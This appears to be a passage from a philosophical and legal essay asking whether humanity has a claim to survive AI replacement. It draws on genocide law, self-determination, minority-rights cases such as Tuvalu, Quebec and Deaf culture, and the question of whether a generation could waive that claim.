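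The transfer of children does not fit easily into this approach, since the children survive. In 2015, in Croatia's case against Serbia, the Court explained that taking children can involve an intent to destroy a group physically because it affects the group's capacity to renew itself and so its long-term survival. This reasoning makes the Convention more useful as a model for humanity. A people can lose its culture while its members and their descendants live on, which is why the boundary between biological and cultural destruction is so contentious. If *Homo sapiens* dies out, it loses its capacity to renew itself wherever that boundary is drawn.

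### What changed in November 2026

The court's ruling in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) matters here mainly for its reasoning on how to prove intent. By nine votes to six, the judges found Myanmar responsible for committing genocide against the Rohingya in northern Rakhine State in 2017. Keitner (2026), in *Parsing the ICJ's Judgment in The Gambia v. Myanmar*, notes that the court had never before held a state responsible for committing genocide. In 2007 it found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but it held Serbia responsible only for failing to prevent and punish that genocide.

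States rarely announce that they intend to destroy a people, so judges usually have to infer that intent from what the states' forces do. Martin explains that the Court demands "fully conclusive" evidence. Without convincing proof of a general plan, it infers intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference would be reasonable. The evidence met this test only for Srebrenica in the Bosnian case, and not at all in the Croatian case.

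In Myanmar's case, the majority relied on hate speech and discriminatory laws, attacks that left neighbouring non-Rohingya areas untouched, sexual violence, attacks on children, and the scale of the operations. DeHahn reports that the Court found security forces killed 1.2 per cent of the Rohingya in the country with genocidal intent. The Court found proof of killing, serious harm and measures to prevent births, but not of conditions of life meant to destroy the group physically.

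The six dissenting judges did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but they thought an aim of driving the Rohingya out, or of punishing them collectively, could reasonably explain what happened. According to *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026), both sides accepted that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference but need not be the only intent. For example, an army can want both to clear land for settlers and to destroy the people who live there.

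Marko Milanovic (*Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) finds that much of the Court's discussion of the definition restates older positions. The exclusion of purely cultural destruction therefore seems to stand. Cohen and Shany (*Gambia v. Myanmar*, 2026) are more critical, arguing that the Court's approach makes genocide hard to distinguish from ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The next test may be South Africa's case against Israel, which is still undecided. Mann (*After Myanmar*, 2026) thinks the new judgment considerably strengthens South Africa's legal position but may make the judges more cautious for political reasons.

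The Rohingya could not have brought the case against Myanmar themselves, because only states can be parties before the International Court of Justice. The Gambia had suffered no injury of its own, but the Court held in 2022 that every party to the Genocide Convention has a legal interest in the others' compliance. In Hohfeld's terms, states owe their treaty duties to one another. A treaty can likewise protect whales without giving them any rights. The groups' lack of legal standing doesn't settle whether states also owe them something. Still, the Convention is much better evidence that states have a duty not to destroy certain groups than that they owe this duty to the groups themselves.

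### Why genocide is more than many murders

Suppose that one dictator kills 8,000 people chosen by lottery from the whole country, and another kills all 8,000 members of a small island people. The number of deaths and the victims' suffering are the same, so if the killing on the island is worse, or wrong in a further way, something else must explain it.

The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, Lemkin's contemporary, preferred to focus on individuals. Martin recounts that Lauterpacht's approach, which used the charge of crimes against humanity, prevailed at the Nuremberg trials. Under this approach, the island killings are still among the worst crimes, but the law need not treat the people itself as an additional victim.

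Lemkin argued that when a nation is destroyed, the rest of the world also loses what that nation would have contributed to a common culture. In 1946 he asked readers to imagine that culture if the Jews had been unable to create the Bible or produce Spinoza, or if the Poles had been destroyed before they produced Copernicus and Chopin. The drafters of the Convention kept a little of this argument in the preamble, which mentions the "great losses" that genocide has inflicted on humanity.

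But this argument makes outsiders the ones entitled to complain. It also suggests that destroying a people matters less if its poems and inventions are unlikely to interest anyone else. Lemkin could reply that nobody can know what a people would have created. That reply still values the people for what it gives others, so it doesn't require the group to have value of its own.

The philosopher Claudia Card looked instead at what the group's members lose. In "Genocide and Social Death" (2003), she argued that the special evil of genocide is the destruction of what she called social vitality, the relationships within and between generations that give people an identity and make their lives meaningful. She took the phrase "social death" from the sociologist Orlando Patterson, who had used it to describe enslaved people cut off from their ancestors and descendants. A survivor of genocide may be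 healthy but have nobody with whom to speak the language, keep the festivals or mourn the dead.

Card's account explains why taking children or suppressing a way of life can belong with mass killing. She thought the phrase "cultural genocide" redundant because she regarded social death as central to every genocide. Her account has more difficulty with the island, where nobody survives to suffer the loss. Card replied that perpetrators often strip people of their social ties before killing them, which makes their deaths worse because they die without the rituals and company that could have made dying bearable. But if the islanders all died instantly in their sleep, Card would have less to say about how their deaths differ from those of the lottery victims.

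Card's account relies only on the value that relationships have in people's lives, so it does not need the group to have final value, the value something has for its own sake. Larry May also traces the harm back to members in *Genocide: A Normative Account* (2010). May is a nominalist about groups, meaning he does not think they exist over and above individuals. In his view, a group in the relevant sense exists because its members and outsiders identify certain people as belonging to it. When someone destroys the group, the members lose a social identity and a status that mattered to them. May also questions why the law protects only four kinds of group, since other memberships can matter just as much to people. If the harm is loss of identity and status, it is hard to see why the law should protect a religious community but not a political movement with equally devoted members.

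Hannah Arendt's account is the least concerned with what individual members of a group lose. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her report on the trial of the Holocaust organiser Adolf Eichmann, she called genocide an attack on "human diversity as such", without which the word "humanity" would have no meaning. She described the Holocaust as a crime against humanity committed on the body of the Jewish people. She also wrote the speech she thought the judges should have made, condemning Eichmann for acting as though he and his superiors had a right to decide who should inhabit the world.

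Arendt can explain the island case even if everyone dies asleep, because the killer has removed one of the peoples among whom humans live. On this account, human diversity seems to matter for its own sake, or at least as part of what makes us human. But that is a claim about humanity as a whole. It does not follow that each people has value of its own, just as someone can value a varied forest without valuing each species in it equally.

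So none of these four accounts strictly requires value-collectivism. A people could have a claim against destruction that goes beyond its members' rights to life, as the argument's opening premise says, because of what its members would lose besides their lives. Someone who takes the Assembly's comparison with homicide literally would also want to say that the people itself has a stake in its survival. That further claim depends on the general dispute about whether groups have value apart from their members.

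None of the four writers was discussing replacement by AI, and their accounts apply to it with mixed results. Lemkin's argument is weaker here because after the last human dies, no wider humanity is left to miss humanity's contributions. AI successors might miss them, but successionists expect those successors to contribute more than we could. On Card's account, the last generation would lose its ties to descendants. But if the replacement were non-violent, people would still have friends, languages and funerals. Card also defined an evil as a harm that comes from someone's inexcusable wrongdoing, which a non-violent replacement might not involve. May's account also helps little, because the last humans could keep their identity and status to the end.

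Arendt's account is a stronger objection to a deliberate plan. Even without hatred or violence, an engineer who set out to build humanity's replacement without asking anyone would be claiming the same authority that Arendt denied to Eichmann, the authority to decide who may inhabit the earth. But if everyone freely chose to have no children, nobody would be deciding this for others, except in the sense that every generation decides whether there will be another.

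### What a replacement case would need

The first obstacle to calling replacement genocide is that the law protects only national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, and humanity is none of these. A lawyer could argue that anyone who intends to end humanity also intends to end the Welsh and the Kurds, but this is strained because the law requires intent to destroy a group "as such", and the plan would target them as humans. Some authors have proposed separate crimes against humanity as a whole, which would avoid the problem.

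Even if humanity were on the list of protected groups, someone would have to commit one of the five acts in Article II. If a government secretly added a harmless contraceptive to the water supply because it thought AI systems would make better use of the planet, it would plainly be imposing measures to prevent births, even if everyone lived comfortably and the last people died of old age. Non-violent replacement would have the same result, but Article II wouldn't cover it because births would stop through people's own choice to live without children.

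Some cases would be harder to classify. The states that wrote the detailed definitions of crimes for the International Criminal Court agreed that children can be transferred "forcibly" without physical force, through threats or by taking advantage of a coercive environment. By analogy, a prosecutor might argue that a government imposes measures to prevent births if it lets parents lose their homes and incomes while childless people keep theirs. A company that sells appealing AI companions does nothing comparable, even if its customers have fewer children as a result.

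Genocide would also require an intent to destroy. Courts generally take this to mean that destruction must be the purpose, though Martin notes a continuing debate about whether knowledge of the result should be enough. On the usual view, the head of an AI laboratory who expects its products to lead to human extinction, but regrets this and carries on for the money, lacks genocidal intent, however reckless the decision. A successionist who builds the same products to end humanity does have such a purpose, and a further desire to make money would not negate it if the approach Klamberg describes applied here. But publicly hoping for humanity's end is not one of the five acts that can constitute genocide.

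Parties to the Convention must also prevent genocide. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that this duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. The duty covers only genocide as Article II defines it. So even if the treaty protected humanity as a whole, a government that saw births falling towards zero because its citizens preferred the company of machines would have no duty under the Convention to intervene.

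## What do peoples and minorities have a right to, besides not being destroyed?

A colonial government can run good hospitals, kill nobody and leave the local language alone, and still make every important decision without asking the people who live there. Most people now think such a government wrongs the people it rules, even though it does not commit genocide. It denies them self-determination, a right that outsiders can violate even while every member of a people is alive and well.

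### A right without a defined holder

In 1945 states wrote self-determination into the UN Charter as a principle for relations between nations. In 1966 the General Assembly adopted two human-rights Covenants that made it a treaty right, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. Under the first article of both, all peoples may freely determine their political status and pursue their own development. More than 170 states have joined each Covenant and so have a legal duty to respect and promote the right.

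A people can exercise its right to self-determination without becoming independent. Under the United Nations (1970) declaration on friendly relations between states, a people may found its own state, associate with or join an existing one, or take any other status that it freely chooses.

The International Court of Justice has applied the right to self-determination mainly to colonies and occupied territories. In its 2024 opinion on Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory, it found that this right also rules out attempts to scatter a people or to weaken its "integrity as a people". Dave-Inder Comar, in *The ICJ's Historic Nod to Self-Determination and Climate Change Impacts* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), thinks this reasoning extends to peoples who lose their homes to climate change. It also helps the case for a right of peoples to go on existing, since a government can break up a people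 by scattering its members, without killing or sterilising anyone.

Neither the Charter nor the Covenants define a "people". The word can mean the whole population of a state or colony. It can also mean a group with its own language and history, which may live in one part of a state or across several states. The Kurds of Turkey belong to the people of Turkey in the first sense, and in the second to a people that also lives in Iraq, Iran and Syria. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings complained in 1956 that the people cannot decide until somebody decides who the people are. Governments have been reluctant to settle the question, because many favoured independence for colonies but not for their own provinces.

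In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled on the federal government's question of whether Quebec could leave Canada on its own decision. The judges accepted that a people can be just part of a state's population, but did not say whether the Québécois were one. They held that a people normally exercises self-determination inside its state. A right to leave arises for colonies, for peoples under foreign domination and perhaps for peoples shut out of government, and the judges found that Quebec was in none of these positions.

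### Texts that mention existence

Few legal texts explicitly recognise a people's right to exist. The main binding one is the Organization of African Unity's *African (Banjul) Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights* (1981), which came into force in 1986 and now binds nearly every African state. Under Article 20, all peoples have a right to existence and an "unquestionable and inalienable right to self-determination". The right to self-determination has limits. When a Katangese movement asked the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights to recognise Katanga's independence from Zaire, the Commission replied in 1995 that Katanga had to find a form of self-determination compatible with Zaire's borders, because the Commission had seen no evidence of abuses grave enough to put those borders in question. The case concerned independence, so it did little to explain what the right to existence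 adds.

The Algiers Declaration (*Déclaration universelle des droits des peuples*, 1976) goes further but binds no state. The Italian politician Lelio Basso initiated it, and more than 80 political and cultural figures signed it, according to the Permanent Peoples' Tribunal's *Algiers Charter*. Article 1 gives every people a right to existence, and Article 27 makes the gravest attacks on that right international crimes. Article 4 forbids subjecting anyone, because of their national or cultural identity, to living conditions that could compromise the identity of their people. This is much wider than the Genocide Convention's ban on conditions meant to destroy a group physically. The Permanent Peoples' Tribunal, an unofficial body that Basso conceived, has used the declaration to judge states since 1979, but they are free to ignore it. The declaration shows what some jurists and activists wanted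 the law to be, but it is poor evidence of what states had accepted.

The main UN text on minorities is a 1992 declaration. In its first article, states undertake to protect the existence and identity of minorities within their territories. The General Assembly adopted the declaration by consensus, but it is a political commitment rather than a treaty. The *Commentary of the Working Group on Minorities to the United Nations Declaration* (2005) explains that only individuals can claim the rights in it, although states owe some of the corresponding duties to minorities as groups. For instance, a state cannot secure a person's right to use a minority language if it lets the community of speakers break up.

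The Working Group reads "existence" broadly. A minority must be able to stay on its land and reach the resources it lives on, and the state must respect its heritage, including its libraries and places of worship. In 1948 states refused to treat attacks on such heritage as genocide, so this protection returned in a weaker form. The Working Group also wants states to avoid policies that have the purpose or effect of assimilating minorities, and to protect minorities from third parties whose activities have that effect, even if nobody intends the minority to disappear. If a similar standard applied to humanity, governments might have duties concerning AI companies that don't intend to replace anyone.

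The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) comes closest to the claim that a people's right to exist goes beyond its members' rights to life. Article 7 gives indigenous individuals rights to life, liberty and security, and separately gives indigenous peoples a collective right to live in freedom, peace and security "as distinct peoples". It also forbids genocide and other violence against these peoples, including the forcible removal of their children. Under Article 8, indigenous peoples and individuals have a right not to suffer forced assimilation or the destruction of their culture. States must also prevent and provide redress for any action that aims to deprive these peoples of their integrity as distinct peoples, or has that effect. States removed the words "cultural genocide" from an earlier draft.

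The vote was 144 to 4, with Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States against, though all four later endorsed the declaration. Like the 1992 text, it is not a treaty, but a state can give it legal force in its own law. In 2021 Canada passed a law committing the federal government to bring Canadian law into line with it.

### Asking first

The 2007 declaration also requires states to seek the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples before taking certain decisions that affect them. Consent is free if nobody has obtained it by threats or manipulation. It is prior if the state asks while the people can still refuse in practice, for example before construction begins. It is informed if they know what is proposed and how it is likely to affect them. The people decide through their own representatives and procedures, so not every member has to agree.

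Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. Article 10 bars states from relocating an indigenous people without its consent. For new laws, Article 19 requires only that the state consult in good faith "in order to obtain" consent, and many governments conclude that they may go ahead if an honest attempt fails. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided a case about the Saramaka, descendants of people who escaped slavery in Suriname, after the state had let loggers and miners onto their land. The Court required consultation for development projects there, and consent as well for large ones that would have a major impact.

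On that sliding scale, a plan to replace humanity would need consent if anything does. Kulveit objects that people now alive have no right to make such a decision for everyone who might follow, partly because nobody has asked for consent. But a duty to obtain a people's consent requires somebody who can give it, and humanity has no equivalent of a council of elders.

### Why belonging matters

The legal texts record what states and activists have agreed on, but they do not explain why a people should have these rights. The best-known philosophical answer comes from Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*. They ask what a group would have to be like for self-government to benefit its members, and they decline to define peoples or nations. They call groups of the right kind "encompassing groups" and list six features that such groups have.

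1. It has a common culture that covers many important parts of life, such as work, family, food and festivals.
2. People who grow up in it take on that culture, which shapes their tastes and the options open to them.
3. Belonging depends partly on recognition by other members.
4. Membership matters to how people see themselves and how others see them.
5. People belong without having to achieve anything. Being a good Irishman is an achievement, but being an Irishman is not.
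6. It is too large for all the members to know one another, so they recognise each other by shared signs and customs.

Supporters of Tottenham Football Club recognise one another easily, but supporting the club does not affect how they marry or what work they can do. Some religious groups and social classes do have all six features, and Margalit and Raz accept that not every encompassing group should govern itself.

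The argument then is that people's lives go well when they succeed in worthwhile pursuits and relationships, and they learn from their culture which ones are available. If the culture decays, they have fewer options. People's self-respect also suffers when others despise a group they identify with. Members therefore have a strong interest in their group's prosperity and standing. Groups without their own government often face persecution or neglect, and members are usually the best judges of whether their group needs independence, so the decision should be theirs.

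The resulting right is limited. The group must form a substantial majority in the territory and want independence in order to protect its culture and self-respect, rather than, for example, to keep the income from a uranium mine. It must be likely to respect the basic rights of everyone who lives there, and its independence must not seriously damage other countries. If these conditions are met, the group's decision stands even if it is a mistake.

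Margalit and Raz hold that a group's interests are not just the sum of its members' interests. For example, an American moon landing may raise the standing of the United States without making any American better off. But they think a group's interests matter morally only because of what the group does for individuals. This view explains why a people with living members has a claim to protection, but it gives much less support to a claim on behalf of a people with no members left, or one whose members would do as well in another culture.

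### A people without land

The Tuvaluans, who number about 10,000, may become the first people in modern times to lose their whole territory but survive. Their Pacific state has around 26 square kilometres of land, most of it barely above the sea. In September 2026 its prime minister, Feleti Teo, told the UN General Assembly that Tuvalu had reclaimed 15.3 hectares of raised ground and was working on another ten, as Global Issues reported in *Tuvalu urges decisive global action as rising seas threaten its future* (2026). Together that is about one per cent of the country. Tuvalu is also preserving its culture and institutions in digital form. It still refuses to give up its homeland, according to PINA's *Tuvalu rejects abandoning homeland, calls for climate protection and energy investment* (2026).

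The case resembles AI replacement in an important way, because nobody burns coal in order to destroy Tuvalu. The law of genocide requires intent to destroy, so it cannot help Tuvalu, but the right to self-determination may. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that sea-level rise "is not without consequences" for the exercise of that right. It added that an established state does not necessarily cease to be a state when it loses one of the elements of statehood, such as its territory.

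These are short remarks in a long, non-binding opinion, and the judges disagreed about them. Comar reports that Vice-President Julia Sebutinde wanted the Court to declare that all states must take all necessary measures to protect the self-determination of the most vulnerable. Judge Peter Tomka thought that statehood and self-determination depended heavily on territory, so a state with no land left would tend to disappear in law as well. The International Law Commission's *Sea-level rise in relation to international law* (2025) records that some states linked the survival of island states to self-determination, while others thought the principle applied mainly to decolonisation.

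The islands have done better politically. In May 2026 the General Assembly affirmed "the continuity of statehood in the face of sea level rise" by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. *Concluding the Normative Synergy on State Continuity* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) points out that states agreed on the outcome but not on the legal means of securing it. A legal decision can keep a state's seat at the UN, but Tuvaluans can remain a people in Margalit and Raz's sense only if their children grow up among other Tuvaluans. That will be harder if they end up in scattered suburbs of Brisbane and Melbourne.

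In the Falepili Union treaty, signed in November 2023, Australia and Tuvalu recognise that Tuvalu's statehood and sovereignty will continue despite sea-level rise, and Australia promises Tuvalu's citizens a way to live, study and work in Australia. Australia awards 280 places a year by ballot. Registrations for the first ballot, in 2025, covered about four-fifths of Tuvalu's population. This does not show that most Tuvaluans have given up on their country, because those who move can return, and people rarely move for a single reason, as McAdam (2026) notes in *Mobility provisions in recent Australia–Pacific bilateral agreements*. But if enough of them chose to stay in Australia, Tuvalu could empty without anyone forcing them out.

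The people of Tuvalu, a small nation, have accepted some loss of control for a better chance of survival. Under Article 4(4) of the treaty, in *Treaty text Falepili Union* from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before it makes any security or defence arrangement with another state, including on policing, ports and telecommunications. Green and Guilfoyle (2024), in *Australia Tuvalu Falepili Union Treaty*, report that some people see this as a serious infringement of Tuvalu's independence. DFAT maintains in its *Explanatory memorandum Falepili Union between Tuvalu and Australia* that the clause does not diminish Tuvalu's international standing and that few arrangements would cause concern. The parties cannot take a dispute about the clause to any court, but either can leave the treaty on twelve months' notice.

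### Losing control without dying out

The AI developer in Teslo's account expected humanity to be permanently disempowered under a benevolent AI. Nobody would have to die in that future and births could continue, so a right against destruction would not help. Self-determination describes the loss much better, because humans would no longer decide their own political status or development. The existing law of self-determination does not cover this case, since it governs relations among states and peoples. Extending it to AI is an analogy, which works only if the reasons behind the right also apply.

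Margalit and Raz's reasons apply only in part to AI rule. They value self-government for its results, and they would have preferred an impartial international tribunal to decide which groups should govern themselves, if a reliable one had existed. A successionist could answer that a wise and fair AI would be such a tribunal, and that it might rule against human self-government. Margalit and Raz have a partial reply, because they hold that people's well-being depends a good deal on whether they feel at home and respected. Humans who felt humiliated under AI rule would therefore be worse off even if the AI governed well. But humans might come to like AI rule. Someone who thinks that permanent disempowerment would wrong even contented humans has to go beyond Margalit and Raz and value self-government for its own sake.

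A people can also give up power voluntarily. Newfoundland was a self-governing dominion of the British Empire until 1934, when, close to bankruptcy, it handed its government to a commission appointed in London. Its voters still had a choice afterwards, and in 1948 they chose, by 52 per cent to 48, to join Canada rather than govern themselves again.

A permanent transfer of power to AI would take self-determination away from everyone born later. If the replacement were non-violent, any violation of that right would occur when AI systems took over the ministries, perhaps a century or more before the last human died. Margalit and Raz think founding a state requires an overwhelming majority with settled convictions because it is so hard to undo. A permanent handover would surely require at least as much, and even a unanimous vote would leave out most of the people who would have to live with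 the result.

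## Can a group's survival bind members who would let it end?

French-speaking parents in Quebec generally cannot send their children to a state-funded English school. Since 1977, the province's Charter of the French Language, often called Law 101, has reserved those schools mainly for children with a parent who went to an English-language school in Canada. The law protects French on a continent where most people speak English, partly by restricting French speakers. The danger to French here comes from its own speakers, who might decide, one family at a time, that English would be more useful to their children.

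### Making sure there are heirs

The best-known defence of such laws is Charles Taylor's *The Politics of Recognition* (1992). When Taylor wrote, Quebec also required firms with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and banned commercial signs in other languages. The Supreme Court of Canada had struck down the ban on signs in 1988, although the judges thought Quebec could require French alongside other languages. Quebec then restored the ban under a clause in Canada's constitution that lets legislatures override some rights for a limited time.

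A government could treat French as a resource, like clean air or parks, and keep it available to anyone who wants it. Taylor points out that Quebec also wants there to be people in future who will want to use French, so its policies "actively seek to create members of the community". Taylor thinks a liberal society may pursue this goal if it respects people who do not share it and never infringes fundamental liberties, such as free speech and the free practice of religion. He considers choosing the language of a shop sign a lesser privilege, which a government may restrict for a strong reason. A shopkeeper could reply that a sign is speech, as the Supreme Court of Canada held in 1988.

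The political theorist Michael Walzer, responding to Taylor in *Multiculturalism* (1994), notes that Norway, France and the Netherlands, like Quebec, use the state to reproduce the majority's language and customs, and that this causes no anxiety there. But he does not think the United States should guarantee the survival of every minority, because that would require partly segregated schools and job quotas, and because most immigrants accepted some risk to their old way of life when they came.

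### The freedom to say no

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to guaranteeing a culture's survival. In a reply to Taylor in the same book, he argues that nobody can conserve cultures as ecologists conserve species. Conserving animals doesn't require their agreement, but a culture continues only if the people who grow up in it are convinced enough to carry it on, and they must be free to change it or leave it for another. A state can make this possible by paying for schools or letting a minority run its own affairs, and Habermas supports such measures. But it cannot guarantee that the culture will survive without taking away its members' freedom to accept or reject it.

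The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has raised a related objection. If cultures survive by adapting, the ordinary freedoms that let people adapt them may be all the protection they need, and special cultural rights would add nothing. Alan Patten's *Cultural Success* tries to answer this objection.

Kwame Anthony Appiah, also replying to Taylor, argues that if parents of Indian origin in Britain may not force a daughter into an arranged marriage, it is hard to see why one generation may force its way of life on the next. But he admits that children do not begin with values of their own, so adults have to pass on something. This admission helps Taylor, because no child chooses a first language, and someone who went to school in French can still learn English and move to Toronto. Habermas's objection therefore applies more strongly to rules that stop adults from leaving a culture than to rules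 about which culture children start in.

Humanity is a species, which Quebec is not, but Habermas's objection still applies to it because humans, unlike pandas, can decide whether to reproduce. A guarantee of survival would mainly threaten the freedom of possible parents, who would have to produce the next generation whether they wanted to or not. Keeping humanity in existence would not commit anyone in that generation to a particular way of life, so they could speak any language and follow any religion or none.

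Appiah also observes that people who want their culture to survive usually want their own descendants to carry it on. Paying unrelated people to speak Quebec French on an island in the South Pacific would not satisfy French Canadians. By the same reasoning, AI systems that still performed Bach and told jokes in Welsh would not satisfy most people who want humanity to survive, unless those people, like Moravec, counted the machines as descendants.

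### Culture as a source of options

Kymlicka's defence of minority cultures starts from individual freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), he calls cultures "contexts of choice" and follows Margalit and Raz in holding that people learn from their culture which options they have. Members of a minority have to struggle for what the majority gets without effort. Since they did not choose this disadvantage, they can fairly ask others to share the burden of removing it.

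This gives living people a claim to support, but Taylor doubts that it justifies anything more. French Canadians and indigenous peoples want their cultures to continue through indefinite future generations, and an argument about what existing people need does not justify that. Kymlicka would probably accept this limit. His *Politics in the Vernacular* (2001) describes the liberal individualist position as holding that once members no longer find a practice worth keeping, the community has no independent interest in it and no right to stop them from dropping it.

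The same book divides the rights a minority might claim into two kinds. External protections limit what the larger society can do to the group, for instance by stopping outsiders from buying its land. Internal restrictions limit what members can do, for instance by punishing those who leave the group's religion. Kymlicka thinks liberals can support external protections unless they let a minority dominate others, as white South Africans did under apartheid. In his view, a group may not take away its members' basic civil and political rights to keep its culture pure. Other liberals accept some internal restrictions if members have an effective right to leave. Newman's service principle also limits internal restrictions, since it requires a group's claims on its members to serve those members.

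A law can protect a group from outsiders and restrict its own members at the same time. A rule that bars outsiders from buying a tribe's land also stops members from selling to them, which makes it harder for members to get a loan. Quebec's rule about schools protects French against English by limiting the choices of French-speaking parents. Kymlicka could still accept that rule on the ground that a place in a state-funded school in one's preferred language is not a basic civil right.

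Jeremy Waldron questions whether people need a culture of their own. *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* takes its picture of the modern self from the novelist Salman Rushdie, whose characters live among several traditions at once. An American child may grow up with the Bible, Roman myths and the Grimms' fairy tales, which do not belong to any single culture. Waldron thinks people need cultural materials to build a life, and these can come from anywhere. He writes that people need culture but "don't need cultural integrity", as quoted in a university handout, *Barry's criticisms of multiculturalism*.

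Kymlicka replies that borrowed stories become real options only when they enter a shared way of life, normally in a shared language, as the Grimms' tales reached American children in English. This shows that people need some working culture, and most adults would find it hard to lose the one they have. But it does not show that their grandchildren would be worse off in another. So Waldron's objection is weak against protecting people who now speak Welsh, but strong against the claim that there must always be Welsh speakers.

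Neither side gives humanity a reason to go on forever, because people who are never born need no options. But the argument does give the last few generations a complaint: as the population fell, they would have fewer possible partners and friends their own age, and eventually too few people for a football team or a choir. AI systems might fill many of these gaps with companions and entertainment, and someone who accepts Waldron's view could hardly object that these did not come from humans.

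### When a member and the group disagree

Two decisions by the UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, concern a member's interests and the survival of a group. The Committee decided both under Article 27, which bars states from denying members of minorities the right to enjoy their culture with others in their group.

Sandra Lovelace was born a Maliseet Indian on the Tobique reserve in New Brunswick. She lost her legal status as an Indian in 1970 when she married a non-Indian man, although Indian men who married non-Indian women kept theirs. When the marriage ended, she wanted to live on the reserve again. Canada argued that it had to define who was an Indian to protect reserve land. It also argued that when the rule began in the nineteenth century, people saw non-Indian husbands as a greater threat to that land than non-Indian wives.

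The Committee decided for Lovelace in *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada* (1981). It considered the continuing effect of the loss of status on her life, but did not rule on whether the loss was sex discrimination, because she had married several years before the Covenant bound Canada in 1976. According to ESCR-Net's *Sandra Lovelace v. Canada*, the Committee reasoned that no community outside the reserve shared her language and culture, and that keeping her out was neither reasonable nor necessary to preserve the group's identity. Canada changed the law in 1985.

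Ivan Kitok, a Sami whose family had bred reindeer for more than a century, lost a similar case against Sweden in 1988. Swedish law reserved reindeer breeding for members of Sami villages, and a member who worked in another occupation for three years could lose that position. Kitok's village refused to take him back. Sweden said it had to limit the number of breeders because the pastures could support only so many animals. The Committee had grave doubts about parts of the law but found no violation, partly because the village still let Kitok graze some reindeer, hunt and fish. It held that a restriction on one member must have a reasonable and objective justification and be necessary for the viability and welfare of the minority as a whole.

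So a group's survival can sometimes justify a burden on a member, if the burden is necessary. But Lovelace and Kitok both wanted to take part in the life of their groups, so the Committee did not have to decide whether a group could keep a member who wanted to leave. Its reasoning in Kitok's case gives little support to the idea that it could.

*Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) comes closer. The US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school at about fourteen, two years early, partly because high school threatened the survival of the Amish way of life. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted. A child who wanted to become a pianist or an astronaut would lose the education those careers require for the sake of the community's survival. The Court did not suggest, however, that the Amish could stop adults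 from leaving.

### Deaf culture and cochlear implants

Many deaf people regard themselves as members of a linguistic minority and write "Deaf" with a capital letter to mark this. Appiah mentions them among the groups that have modelled their demands for recognition on those of ethnic groups. Sign languages have their own grammar, and Deaf communities have their own schools, clubs, jokes and theatre. But more than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, so most signers learned the culture from other deaf people, often at school, and each new generation comes largely from families outside the community.

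A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals and sends them to the auditory nerve. It works best for spoken language when surgeons fit it in early childhood. American regulators approved implants for children in 1990, and the following year the National Association of the Deaf condemned the decision, though it has since softened its position. In 2004 the linguist Trevor Johnston estimated that Australia had only about 6,500 deaf people who signed, and predicted that their number would fall steeply. He attributed the decline to several causes, including implants, mainstream schooling and better medical care.

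In "Defending Deaf Culture" (2005) and "Implants and Ethnocide" (2010), the philosopher Robert Sparrow examined whether this amounts to ethnocide, the destruction of a culture rather than its members. Sparrow thinks the charge should be taken seriously if Deaf people are a cultural minority. People would be suspicious of a medical programme that gave nearly every child of some other minority the majority's language and left no one to carry on the minority's culture.

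Critics of this argument focus on the child's interests. Dena Davis argued in 1997 that children have a right to an open future, and that parents should not choose deafness for a child because it closes off too much of that future. Neil Levy accepted in 2002 that Deaf culture is a genuine culture, but denied that its survival could justify keeping implants from children whose parents wanted them. A hearing mother who chooses an implant for her son wants to talk to him and give him a wider choice of work and friends. She does not seem to wrong the Deaf community, since her son has not yet joined it and she has never belonged to it. If thousands of parents do the same, the community may disappear without any of them having wronged it.

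The community may still have some claims. Some implant programmes advised parents to keep children away from signing, for fear that it would delay their speech. A state could instead pay for children with implants to learn both a signed and a spoken language, and give deaf adults interpreters for as long as they needed them. These external protections would make it easier for Deaf culture to continue without requiring anyone to keep a child deaf.

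Non-violent replacement also ends a group through separate choices, each of them defensible. It is harder to justify in one respect, because the implant benefits an actual child. People who have no children because they prefer the company of AI may benefit themselves, but no human child benefits.

### Could a generation waive the claim?

Someone who has a right can often release others from the duty to respect it, as a friend can if you've promised them a lift to the airport. If everyone alive were content for humanity to end, perhaps they could release AI developers from any duty not to replace it.

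Whether living humans could waive humanity's claim to survive depends on who holds it. On the collective conception, the members hold it jointly, so they could presumably waive it if they all agreed, but a majority could not waive it for everyone. Suppose 99 per cent of people voted to let AI systems take over the planet. The remaining one per cent would number more than 80 million and could continue humanity by themselves. The majority may decline to have children, but their vote gives nobody permission to stop the minority from having them.

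On the corporate conception, humanity itself holds the claim, and living people are like the trustees of an old charity, who may run it but not give it away. Even if everyone alive agreed to waive the claim, they might have no power to do so. This makes the right harder to lose but also stranger, because it could bind every living human for the sake of an entity that has no other living members.

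Kulveit's objection that people now alive have no right to decide for those who might follow is strongest when there will be people who follow. A generation that gave AI permanent control and went on having children would subject those children to a decision they had no part in, but a generation that had no children would leave nobody after it to live under that decision. If possible people had a claim to be born, every couple who stopped at two children would have wronged somebody. Anyone who thinks that a unanimous, childless generation would still wrong someone therefore does better to say that it wrongs humanity, and must accept the corporate conception and its difficulties.

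### A duty to have children

If humanity has a claim to continue, and only more births can sustain it, somebody may seem to have a duty to become a parent. Enforcing such a duty can lead to deaths, as it did in communist Romania. In 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government banned most abortions to raise the population, and contraceptives were hard to get. The birth rate nearly doubled within a year, then fell again as people found ways around the ban. Roughly 10,000 women died from unsafe abortions before the regime collapsed in 1989.

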